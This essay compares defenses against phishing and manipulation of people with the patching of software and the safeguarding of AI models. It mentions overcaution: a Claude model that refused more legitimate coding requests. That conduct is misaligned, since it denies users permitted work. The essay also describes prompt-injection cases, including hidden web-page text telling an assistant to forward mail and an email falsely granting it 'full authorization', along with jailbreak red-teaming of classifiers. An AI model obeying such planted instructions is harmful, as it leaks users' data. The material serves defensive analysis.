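# Why defenses against the manipulation of people lag behind defenses of AI models

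## Attacks on people, attacks on models, and what counts as a defense

Attackers have long had two ways into a computer system. They can exploit a flaw in a program, or they can trick someone who already has access. Security specialists call the second method social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into acting against their own or their employer's interest. Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI systems behind current chatbots, have added a third target, because they are software that an attacker can fool with words.

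A common claim is that defenses for people lag behind defenses for machines, including AI models. The usual explanation is that engineers can often fix a software flaw once and send the fix to every affected machine, but nobody can correct human gullibility that way.

### Two attacks on one office

An employee gets an email that seems to come from the personnel department. It announces a changed vacation policy and links to a copy of the company's login page, where staff must log in to read the policy. The employee types a password, and the attacker uses it to enter the real system as that employee. This is phishing, which is social engineering by message, usually to obtain a password, a click or a payment. The story about the vacation policy is the lure. If the attacker tailors the message to one target, the attack is spear phishing. The *phishing* entry in the glossary of the US National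 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the counterfeit login page among its definitions. NIST's *social engineering* entry is wider in that some of its definitions cover fraud as well as stolen information, so a scam that ends in a bank transfer counts too.

Suppose the same employee asks an AI assistant that can read and send the company's mail to summarize a web page. The page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any assistant to forward the user's recent mail to an outside address. The employee can't see the instruction, but the assistant reads it and forwards the mail. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an AI model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. Fortune (2025) described such attacks in its coverage of AI-powered browsers.

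A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets an AI model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. NIST (2025) classes it as a direct attack because the person typing is the attacker. In the web-page case, the person typing is the victim, and the attacker is whoever wrote the page. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, though many writers drop the word "indirect". Phishing is the human counterpart of indirect prompt injection, since in both an outsider supplies the words and a target with access acts on them.

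OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing emails, and the two seem to be growing more alike. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers tried against ChatGPT. The email opens with a pleasantry, mentions a meeting last Thursday and lists some dull tasks about a restructuring. Further down, it claims that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to take an employee's name and address from the mailbox and submit them to a supposed compliance system. Any fraud investigator would recognize the technique of slipping a false claim of authority into routine business.

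The likeness between attacks on people and attacks on models has a limit. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that an LLM has no built-in boundary between text it should obey and text it should only read. The model receives both as one stream and predicts the next piece of text from it. His example is a recruiting tool that scores job applications. If an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the tool to approve it, the tool may treat that sentence as an instruction. A human recruiter who found the sentence would know at once who wrote it and why.

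OpenAI also uses a scheme from older security engineering that fits both attacks. The attacker needs a source, which is a way to get words in front of the target, and a sink, which is an action that does damage in the wrong context. The source and sink are the inbox and the fake login page for the employee, and the web page and the power to send mail for the assistant. A defender can filter at the source, make the target harder to fool, or limit what the sink allows. OpenAI compares its assistant to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so a separate system caps the amount.

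A defense in this broad sense is anything that lowers the chance of a successful attack or the damage from one, even if the target is as easy to fool as before. Some defenses add friction, meaning a deliberate delay, question or extra step before a risky action. Others are protective assistants, which are AI systems that read messages or conversations on a person's behalf and warn, advise or block. Any defense that sorts harmful from harmless will also produce false positives, which are harmless messages, payments or conversations flagged as harmful.

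### Persuasion and manipulation

A phishing email is plainly fraud, but manipulation can be harder to distinguish from persuasion when an AI model talks with someone at length about money, health or politics. Persuasion is influence on beliefs or choices, and it may work through reasons the person can weigh. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, often by hiding its purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami et al., 2026) makes much the same distinction. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, does too, and treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. In that study's account, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny, while manipulation gets around that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts.

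That is clear enough until someone has to apply it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions and found that they rest on some mix of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each gives trouble:

- An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. But it may have the incentive and never act on it.
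- Intent would separate a systematic pattern from an accident. Researchers do not agree on how to measure it in a model.
- Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it: influence that a person knows about and assents to is persuasion, and influence that a person knows about and does not assent to is coercion. It is less clear what the person must be unaware of. Someone may know that an algorithm picks their videos without knowing what its training rewarded.
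- Harm calls for a judgment about which changes in a person are bad. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly through inertia, and one can see that as a benefit or as an end run around people's deliberation.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) summarizes the definition that Carroll and colleagues favor, under which a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Tarsney objects to requiring intent because it is difficult to attribute intentions to a model, even in the "as if" form. He also objects to requiring covertness because an advertisement can manipulate people who know it is an advertisement.

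Tarsney's own definition looks at effects. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice further from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning that she has seen all the publicly available information that bears on it and has had enough time to think. Deception is the same thing for beliefs, where the idea takes a numerical form. Suppose a person gives some claim a probability p and would give it q under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that tends to move her to p′ is deceptive if

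|p′ − q| > |p − q|.

If p is 0.3 and q is 0.6, a message that moves her down to 0.2 is deceptive. A message that moves her up to 0.95 is also deceptive, because it leaves her 0.35 away from q when she started 0.3 away. Choices have no such scale, so Tarsney asks only whether, from the semi-ideal vantage point, she would rank the option she took below the one she would have taken if left alone.

Much of the disagreement is over whether to define manipulation by its method or its result. If an adviser is so reliable that people follow its advice without thinking, it bypasses deliberation, which looks bad if manipulation is judged by method. Under Tarsney's definition, though, this isn't manipulation so long as the advice is good. A con that never works on anyone also isn't manipulation under Tarsney's definition, but Akbulut and colleagues count the attempt itself as a harm because it disregards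 the target's autonomy. Researchers have not settled how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction contentious in practice.

Two people testing a defense can agree that a program crashed, but they may disagree about whether a chatbot's emotional appeal was manipulative. If they disagree and a filter blocks the appeal, one of them will call that a false positive.

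### How engineers repair software

A patch is a software change that removes a known flaw and can be copied to every affected machine. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of software flaws, covers the process from the discovery of a flaw to the deployment of a remedy. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for NIST, focuses on what an organization does with a patch once it exists. Together, the two guides give six steps.

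1. Find the flaw. A researcher discovers that some input makes the program misbehave.
2. Reproduce it. Someone else triggers the failure again, confirms that the report is accurate and judges how serious it is.
3. Write a fix. This is normally the vendor's job.
4. Test the fix. The vendor, and often the customer too, checks that the flaw is gone and that nothing else has broken.
5. Distribute it. Each affected machine receives the same change, in large organizations mostly by automatic means.
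6. Confirm that it holds. Administrators check that the patch has taken effect, and they go on checking, because a user may remove it or a backup may restore the old version.

Anthropic runs most of this sequence in public. Its Claude models search open-source programs for flaws, and outside security firms reproduce many of the findings before Anthropic reports them. Each program's maintainers then write and release the patch. Anthropic tracks the findings on a dashboard, where it cautions about step five that users may not have widely installed a patch after its release.

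Ordinary patching often falls short of the ideal in other ways. Souppaya and Scarfone note that a patch can arrive months after the flaw becomes public, or never, if the vendor has dropped the product. Installing a patch can open a new security hole, and many organizations cannot keep up with the volume. It would be unfair to hold human defenses to a standard that software does not meet. Still, Souppaya and Scarfone single out patches and upgrades as the only responses that remove a flaw completely while keeping the program's functions. A firewall only makes the flaw harder to reach, and insurance only spreads the cost. A mail filter protects a gullible reader in roughly the way a firewall protects a flawed program.

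It also matters whether a fix stops one attack or a whole class of them. In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free. AT&T could change its signaling tones or try to keep them secret, but this kind of attack remained possible until the 1980s, when a new system carried control signals on a separate channel from voices. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* uses this history as a warning about LLMs, whose commands and data still share a channel. Developers can easily block a known prompt injection, but endless others remain. Database programmers have a remedy for all SQL injection, an old attack that smuggles commands into a database through a form field, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever get one. A company that warns its staff about the vacation-policy email is in a similar position, since next week's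 lure will be about something else.

Applied to people, the six steps become practical questions. Does anyone know what the weakness is? Does a second team find it too? Does a specific change reduce it? Can people still answer their genuine mail after that change? Can the change reach everyone who is exposed? Does it still work months later, against an attacker who has changed the story? Steps three and five look like the hard ones, because nobody can edit a person or copy the edit to someone else.

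### What "lag" could mean

The claim that protection of people lags can mean that attacks on people succeed more often than attacks on software or models. It can also mean that the available fixes for people are less reliable, in that they do worse on the six steps, or that companies, governments and researchers put less work and money into protecting people.

The claim may well be true in one of these senses and false in another. If a model fell for more tricks than the average employee does, but its developer could retrain it and replace every copy overnight, people would be ahead on success and behind on reliability. If a firm spent heavily on security courses that changed nothing, it would lack everything except effort. Evidence for the claim in one sense is easy to mistake for evidence in all of them.

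Success rates for attacks on people and attacks on models are hard to compare because they measure different things. Phishing studies usually report the failure rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a simulated phishing message. Tests of models often report the share of attack attempts that work, or whether any attempt works at all. Sending one message to each of a thousand employees is a different experiment from sending a thousand messages to one model, even if both results are percentages. Changes in these rates can also be misread, because a fall from 12% to 10% is both a drop of two percentage points and a relative drop of one sixth.

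Smith and colleagues observe that research on AI manipulation has mostly described and measured the problem, with little work on intervening during a conversation. This supports the claim about effort, but only for one young field. It leaves out what companies spend on mail filters and what banks spend on fraud controls, which is probably far more.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a weakness might be hard to fix, but it cannot measure the weakness's size. In adversarial tests, researchers attack a system to see how well its defense holds up against a determined opponent. The most informative tests use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, because a defense that stops only earlier attacks can look excellent until someone studies it.

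Laboratory experiments are better at isolating causes. Akbulut and colleagues had some participants talk with a model that was pursuing a covert goal and others read information cards, then compared the two groups' beliefs and decisions. Researchers can't ethically do participants real harm, so such studies measure stand-ins, like a shift in opinion or a commitment of money. Akbulut and colleagues' measure also counts any change of mind, whether it came from honest argument or manipulation, so they call it persuasive efficacy and avoid the word "manipulative".

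Field trials are somewhat less controlled but more realistic. They can show whether instruction changes how employees handle the mail in their own inboxes. This includes embedded training, in which people receive anti-phishing instruction at the moment they click on a simulated phishing message. Records from deployed filters, login systems and payment delays show how a defense performs against real criminals and at full scale, but they often lack an unprotected group for comparison, and the company that publishes the figures may be selling the defense. Laws and company policies show who must act and who bears the loss when protection fails, but not whether the protection works.

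## Theory: why a person cannot be patched like software

A program and its copies normally respond to the same input in the same way every time, and all six steps of software repair depend on this consistency. People differ from one another, and the same person may click on a link in a message on Monday and delete a similar message on Tuesday. Some of the steps also fail for people for other reasons.

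### Finding the flaw

An engineer can call a program's behavior a flaw because somebody intended the program to behave differently. Ginis and Klein point out in an opinion piece for the newspaper De Standaard that software has an intended function and human cognition does not, so it is much less clear what counts as exploiting a mind. Victims are also poor at reporting manipulation, because a shift in belief is harder to notice than missing money, and people usually justify the new belief afterward, if they notice the change at all.

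Phishing is a clearer case, since nobody wants employees to give passwords to thieves. But phishers exploit behavior that employers need. Staff are supposed to open attachments from customers and follow instructions from human resources. An employee who called to verify every request would get little done.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier once gave 20 euros to a stranger who said he was a doctor, had lost his wallet and needed a taxi to an emergency. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes him explaining that once he had accepted that the man was a doctor, it made sense to trust him with the money, and that it is awkward to call someone a fraud to his face. Anyone who stopped trusting strangers in this way would also turn away real doctors who needed help.

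No one can specify exactly which messages a person should refuse, either. "Our bank details have changed, so please pay this month's invoice into the new account" is honest if the supplier has changed banks and fraudulent if a thief wrote it. A rule about wording cannot separate the two cases because the words are identical. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) had participants sort genuine and phishing emails that contained varying numbers of phishing-related signals. Extra signals made participants more likely to classify phishing emails correctly, but each one cut the odds of a correct answer on genuine emails by about 32%, which would reduce three right answers for every wrong one to about two.

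Some of the old cues are also disappearing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that LLM-written phishing emails were worded more like genuine emails than older phishing emails were. Teaching people to look for clumsy wording will do little against these emails.

### Reproducing the failure

A phishing email that fools one employee may not fool the next, partly because people differ in lasting traits. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* links vulnerability to older age, lower cognitive ability and a gene variant. In *Phishing in Dark Waters*, Martin (2019) found that cognitive ability predicted how susceptible staff at the Texas Department of Transportation were before training.

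*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) also found that people perform differently when they judge whether an email is phishing than when they decide what to do with it, which is usually their task at work.

What a second team can reproduce, then, is a rate. Even a low rate becomes a high one over repeated attempts. Suppose that every message has a 10% chance of getting a click from any employee, whatever that employee did with earlier messages. The chance of clicking at least once in eight tries is

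1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

In a trial with hospital staff, Ho and colleagues found that 56% clicked at least once. This is close to the 57% expected over eight messages if every person had an independent 10% chance of clicking on each one. The match does not prove that clicks are independent or that everyone runs the same risk, because differences between people lower the figure while differences between messages raise it. If half the staff never clicked and the other half clicked on 20% of messages, the average click rate would still be 10%, but only 42% of staff would click at least once. If seven messages each fooled 5% of staff and an eighth fooled 45%, the average would also be 10%, but 62% would click at least once.

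The two effects can cancel out. Suppose half the staff are four times as likely to click as the rest. They click on each of seven ordinary lures 8% of the time and on one excellent lure 72% of the time, while their colleagues click 2% and 18% of the time. The average click rate is 10%, and 57% of staff click at least once, the same as if everyone had a 10% chance of clicking on each lure. The 57% figure is therefore not enough to decide whether to give the more susceptible half extra protection, which would be an obvious first step in this workplace but pointless in one where everyone runs the same risk.

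### Writing a fix and testing it

Training is the usual fix for people, and a fair test of it has to include genuine mail as well as phishing. Researchers can score such a test with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer can tell a signal from background noise.

The theory assumes that every email leaves the reader with some impression of how suspicious it is. Phishing emails make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader says "scam" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Two numbers then describe the reader. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that the two kinds of email make, so it measures the ability to discriminate. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, so it measures the willingness to say "scam". If H is the share of phishing emails that the reader flags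 and F is the share of genuine emails that the reader flags, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A negative c means that the reader is quick to say "scam".

Here is an invented employee before a course, and then after each of two possible courses.

| | Phishing flagged | Genuine mail flagged | d′ | c |
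|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| After a course that only adds suspicion | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| After a course that improves judgment | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |

Either course cuts the share of phishing emails the employee misses from 31% to 16%. A company that tests staff only with simulated phishing would see the same improvement from both and could not tell that one had made the employee distrust half of all genuine mail.

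In the 2016 experiments by Canfield and colleagues, participants behaved cautiously, and the worse they thought the consequences would be, the less willing they were to treat an email as legitimate. They were still vulnerable because their ability to detect phishing was limited. Caution moved their threshold but did not make phishing emails easier to tell from legitimate ones. Martin found that training based on information reduced susceptibility, while appeals to fear did not work. The training affected sensitivity and the threshold differently.

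People can also learn a lesson correctly and misapply it. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, a study of training by voice assistant, reports that people in every training group were too suspicious of genuine messages. One participant rejected a real email from a mayor's office because a mayor is an authority and phishers invoke authority. The participant had learned the cue correctly, but genuine emails can also come from authorities.

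Researchers can run into this suspicion themselves. *Better beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019) analyzed experiments in which one message checked whether participants were paying attention by asking them to answer that it was not a phishing email. So many participants found the message suspicious and marked it as phishing that the researchers dropped the check.

### Copying the fix and confirming that it holds

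A million people have to learn a lesson separately, and some will learn it badly. Ginis and Klein propose a shared registry of known manipulation techniques, modeled on databases of software flaws. The registry could help with the first step of repair and might warn people sooner about a new trick, but each person would still have to learn the defense.

A partial fix helps less than it seems to when an attacker needs only one success. Kaivanto notes that an intruder can use a single user's account as a staging ground, so a whole network's risk depends on individual decisions. Suppose an attacker writes to 20 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If a course lowers each employee's chance to 8.3%, it prevents one click in six, but the chance of at least one click is still 1 − 0.917²⁰, or 82%. To reduce that to 10%,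 the course would have to lower each employee's chance to about 0.5%.

The calculation best fits attacks in which the first stolen password does most of the damage. If each click costs the company a similar sum, the course is worth more, because it cuts the expected number of clicks from 2 to 1.7, and losses by about a sixth. One unpatched server can also let an intruder in, but an administrator can list the servers that lack the patch and has no such list of vulnerable employees.

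This also makes the last step, confirming that the fix holds, difficult. People forget lessons on their own, and attackers change their stories in the meantime. Practice would help if it came with feedback, but Canfield and colleagues point out that feedback from phishing is seldom clear or timely, because a thief may take someone's details without their knowledge or use their account only to reach a more distant target.

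People are poor judges of whether they have learned to spot phishing. In the two experiments in *Better beware*, 250 participants each judged 40 emails and stated their confidence in every answer. Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, and participants were consistently overconfident about the phishing emails. The second experiment also monitored participants' home computers with software. Participants who were more reliably confident when right than when wrong were less likely to have malicious files on their machines. Knowing when one is unsure seems useful in itself, perhaps because people can then check.

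### Why most alarms are false

One alternative to teaching people is to give them a detector. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is a scam and that a detector catches 99% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 messages:

- 100 are scams, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the detector flags 999 of them.

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%. Someone who receives 100 messages a day would see roughly one false alarm a day and one real scam every ten days. For nine in ten alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one honest message in 9,000. Catching the last 1% of scams would hardly change the result, because the false alarms come from honest messages, which far outnumber scams.

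Unaided people do far worse on this measure. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants who knew they were looking for phishing correctly judged about three in four phishing emails and about three in four genuine ones. If they were equally accurate in an inbox where one message in 1,000 is a scam, only about one in 330 of the messages they suspected would be a scam. Trusting email is therefore a sensible default. Asking for more information would often settle a doubtful case, but participants chose to do so for only 8% of phishing emails and 7% of genuine ones.

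In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) observes that users have learned to ignore security warnings because false alarms are constant. He had argued in 2009 that ignoring security advice can be rational, because following it costs users more than it saves them.

### The case that people are already vigilant

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are not gullible. He proposes that they have mechanisms of "open vigilance" for weighing a message's source, its arguments and its fit with what they already know. On this view, mass persuasion by propagandists and advertisers mostly fails.

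The evolutionary argument is that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, so people could become open to so much information only by becoming able to check it. Mercier thinks that the mind is conservative at its core, so people who cannot think properly become more stubborn. His essay for Reason, *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, rejects the comparison between a tired or distracted mind and a computer with outdated security software, because that comparison assumes a gullible core under a layer of protection.

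As evidence, he cites the "brainwashing" of American prisoners in the Korean War. Of about 4,400 captives, 23 chose to go to China, and he suspects that none was a real convert, since some had collaborated and feared a court-martial at home. He adds that early experiments on subliminal advertising were made up. Harkness (2020), reviewing the book, cites the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi's finding that the most trusting participants were also the best at working out whom to trust. In signal detection terms, they combined a low willingness to say "scam" with high sensitivity. Harkness explains that people learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting and sometimes getting hurt, feedback that phishing rarely provides.

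Mercier's case seems strong against the fear that clever messages could convert whole populations, but it is weaker as reassurance about fraud. Traditions of Conflict replies that if people reject messages that clash with their views and plans, they may be credulous toward messages that fit them. The email about the vacation policy asks for an ordinary action that the employee already expects to perform, so it doesn't have to change anyone's worldview. Fraud can also succeed at a much lower rate. Mercier calls 23 prisoners out of 4,400 a pitiful result, and for an army it was, but a phisher who writes to 4,400 employees may need to fool only one.

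A separate reply, from Maynard (2026) in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, concerns the cues that vigilance relies on. Maynard argues that people look for reasons to doubt a message and tend to accept it provisionally when they find none. A fluent explanation from a person suggests knowledge, and patient attention suggests goodwill, because both take effort. An LLM produces both with almost no effort. Maynard calls these cues "honest non-signals", since the fluency is real but is little evidence that the content is true. He limits the argument to assistants built to be helpful, though a scammer could presumably exploit the same cues. He also concedes that people learn some of their vigilance, as they learned to discount advertising, so they may adjust to AI as well. His hypothesis still needs direct tests.

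Mercier responded to some worries about AI in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that the bottleneck in persuasion is attention, because there are already more articles than anyone can read and another thousand would go unread. He accepted that an exchange of arguments in which each side can respond to the other does change minds, but found it hard to imagine how anyone could scale it up. He added that he did not know much about LLMs.

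Chatbots weaken that last point, because one model can hold many conversations at once. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports persuasion toward false beliefs of the kind that vigilance should stop. According to an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre España, AI models persuade people politically by supplying dense streams of information, whether or not it is true, and are not "superhuman persuaders". Mercier's point about attention still partly holds, since a chatbot cannot persuade someone who won't talk to it, but people who bring it their questions have already given it their attention.

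### Why scammers tell implausible stories

Conversation has also taken criminals a lot of effort, and Herley shows how this affects their choice of victims. Of the scam emails he examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of a promised fortune and 34% named another West African country. Scammers use this story even though most people recognize it at once and they could easily name a different country.

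Herley argues that scammers tell absurd stories to reduce false positives, the many people who would reply but back out before paying. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. An absurd story puts these people off at the start, so the scammer spends time only on the few who are most susceptible.

Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them and C the cost of a wasted conversation. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

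d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer can profit from pursuing everyone only if the gain from a payer is more than 99 times the cost of pursuing a non-payer. Otherwise the scammer has to choose targets, and will sometimes choose wrongly. In Herley's main example, the scammer can tell a random payer from a random non-payer 90% of the time, and the gain is nine times the cost. If 10% of the population would pay, the most profitable plan is to pursue 82% of the payers and 18% of everyone else. If only 1% would pay, the most profitable plan is to pursue 34% of the payers and 1.3% of everyone else. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number of actual victims almost 24-fold, because finding most of the payers would cost more than it brings in.

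Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may copy a format that once worked, while more profitable scams use other stories. Some frauds also include an offline step, such as a meeting with a fake government minister, which is easier to stage in the scammers' own country. These are fair objections to Herley's account of the scammers' motives, but the arithmetic of costs applies whatever their reasons for mentioning Nigeria.

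That arithmetic changes if an LLM handles the correspondence. If 1% of people would pay, and the cost of a conversation falls to an eleventh while the gain stays the same, the gain becomes 99 times the cost. On Herley's curve, the scammer's most profitable plan then goes from pursuing 34% of the payers to pursuing 82%, so the number of victims rises about 2.4-fold. The share of the population that the scammer draws into conversation rises from 1.6% to 19%. An absurd opening story would then lose the scammer more money than it saved. People who now laugh at scam emails could expect more plausible ones, sent by a scammer whose LLM keeps answering if they reply.

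This is a calculation from a model, and the cost of fraud will not fall to zero. Herley notes that a thief who has stolen bank passwords still has to recruit and manage "mules" to move the money. He proposes wasting scammers' time by feeding them plausible fake victims. This would work less well if the scammers had machines talk to the victims, but defenders could also use LLMs to play the fake victims, which would lower their own costs.

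## Adversarial tests: how well software and AI models are defended

The claim that protection of people lags is based on the assumption that software and AI models are well protected. Software has a working system for fixing flaws, though it is slow and has recently gotten worse. AI models have partial remedies, and most of the published ones that researchers put to a hard test failed it.

### Public records and deadlines

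A flaw in a widely used program normally gets a numbered entry in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that the vendor, its customers and outside researchers know they are discussing the same flaw. The list grew by 93,450 entries between January and early November 2026, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a blog post from VulnCheck, which sells data on such flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter catalog of flaws that attackers have already exploited, which helps administrators decide what to fix first.

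Announcing a flaw before a patch exists would help attackers, so researchers usually tell the vendor privately and set a date for publishing, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the customary deadline is 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws the company reports in January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

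Many consumer programs install updates automatically. A browser or phone downloads the patch and applies it, often without asking the user. Companies are slower because they often test a patch before installing it on important machines.

### How long known flaws stay open

The best-known figures on patching come from the annual breach report of Verizon, the US telecommunications company. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Attackers began 31% of these breaches by exploiting a software flaw. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that this method overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. The ranking covers only successful break-ins, so it doesn't show how often each kind of attempt succeeds and can't prove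 that programs are easier to attack than people. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that software security is a solved problem.

Verizon also studied how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalog, the ones they have most reason to fix. CyberScoop reports that they fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Organizations partly fixed another 58% and left 16% unfixed, according to Blizine (2026). The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws they fully fixed. If so, the typical flaw stays open somewhere in the organization for longer than 43 days.

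Security Point Break (2026) gives Verizon's totals for vulnerability instances, which count the same flaw again wherever it turns up. The organizations fixed 63.7 million instances in 2025, about 30% more than in the previous year, but they fell further behind because the number of instances rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. These figures predate the release of the AI models that are now best at finding flaws.

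### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with unusual hacking ability, so they could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The program later added about 150 organizations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

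Finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source programs, many of which depend on volunteers. By late May it had reported 1,596 flaws to the programs' maintainers, who had patched 97. By November 2, according to Anthropic, it had reported 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629. The share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number unpatched had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

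Reports take up maintainers' time, and some are mistaken or exaggerated. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but a real bug may still be too minor to justify the time a maintainer would spend on it.

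Even the number of patches is in dispute. VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in the public ledger that accompanies Anthropic's dashboard. Of these, 15 were new since September, while the dashboard's total rose by 208 over roughly the same period. Garrity suspects that nobody has checked the ledger carefully. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, written after the May report, Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing details. Anthropic says it withholds them because details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk.

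Companies have done better with their own code. Business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the difference is largely because a company that owns the code can fix it without going through disclosure and waiting for a volunteer.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing attacks that exploit known flaws, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing also involved up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search.

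That uncertainty matters little for a comparison with the protection of people, because the extra findings reflect a large effort to defend software whether they came from a better model or a bigger budget. So far, the effort has produced more findings than defenders can use, and Epoch AI's finding about attacks means that slow patching will be riskier than it used to be.

### How developers defend an AI model

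Developers of AI models rely mostly on three kinds of defense. They can train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to refuse jailbreaks and ignore instructions hidden in documents. They can add classifiers, separate AI systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs. If the model works as an agent, which can take actions such as sending mail or running programs, they can restrict those actions.

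Training changes the model itself, but it can make the model overcautious, much as a security course can make employees suspicious of everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in hacking-related coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. At least part of that change looks like a lower threshold for refusing rather than better judgment.

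Anthropic's classifiers have the most detailed public record. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design. The developers write a "constitution" that lists which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable. A language model generates many examples from it, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. To cover a new danger, the developers can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

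The first version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Its second classifier read the answer without the question, so it could miss harmful answers that look innocent on their own.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. That was safer but took 50% more compute, so they put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, the lighter check is a probe, a small formula that reads the protected model's internal activity. It adds almost no compute because the model has to produce that activity anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads only to a check by the larger classifier.

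Anthropic compared versions by paying people to break them. Testers had to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
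|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, as rebuilt for the comparison | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| With a cheap first check | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

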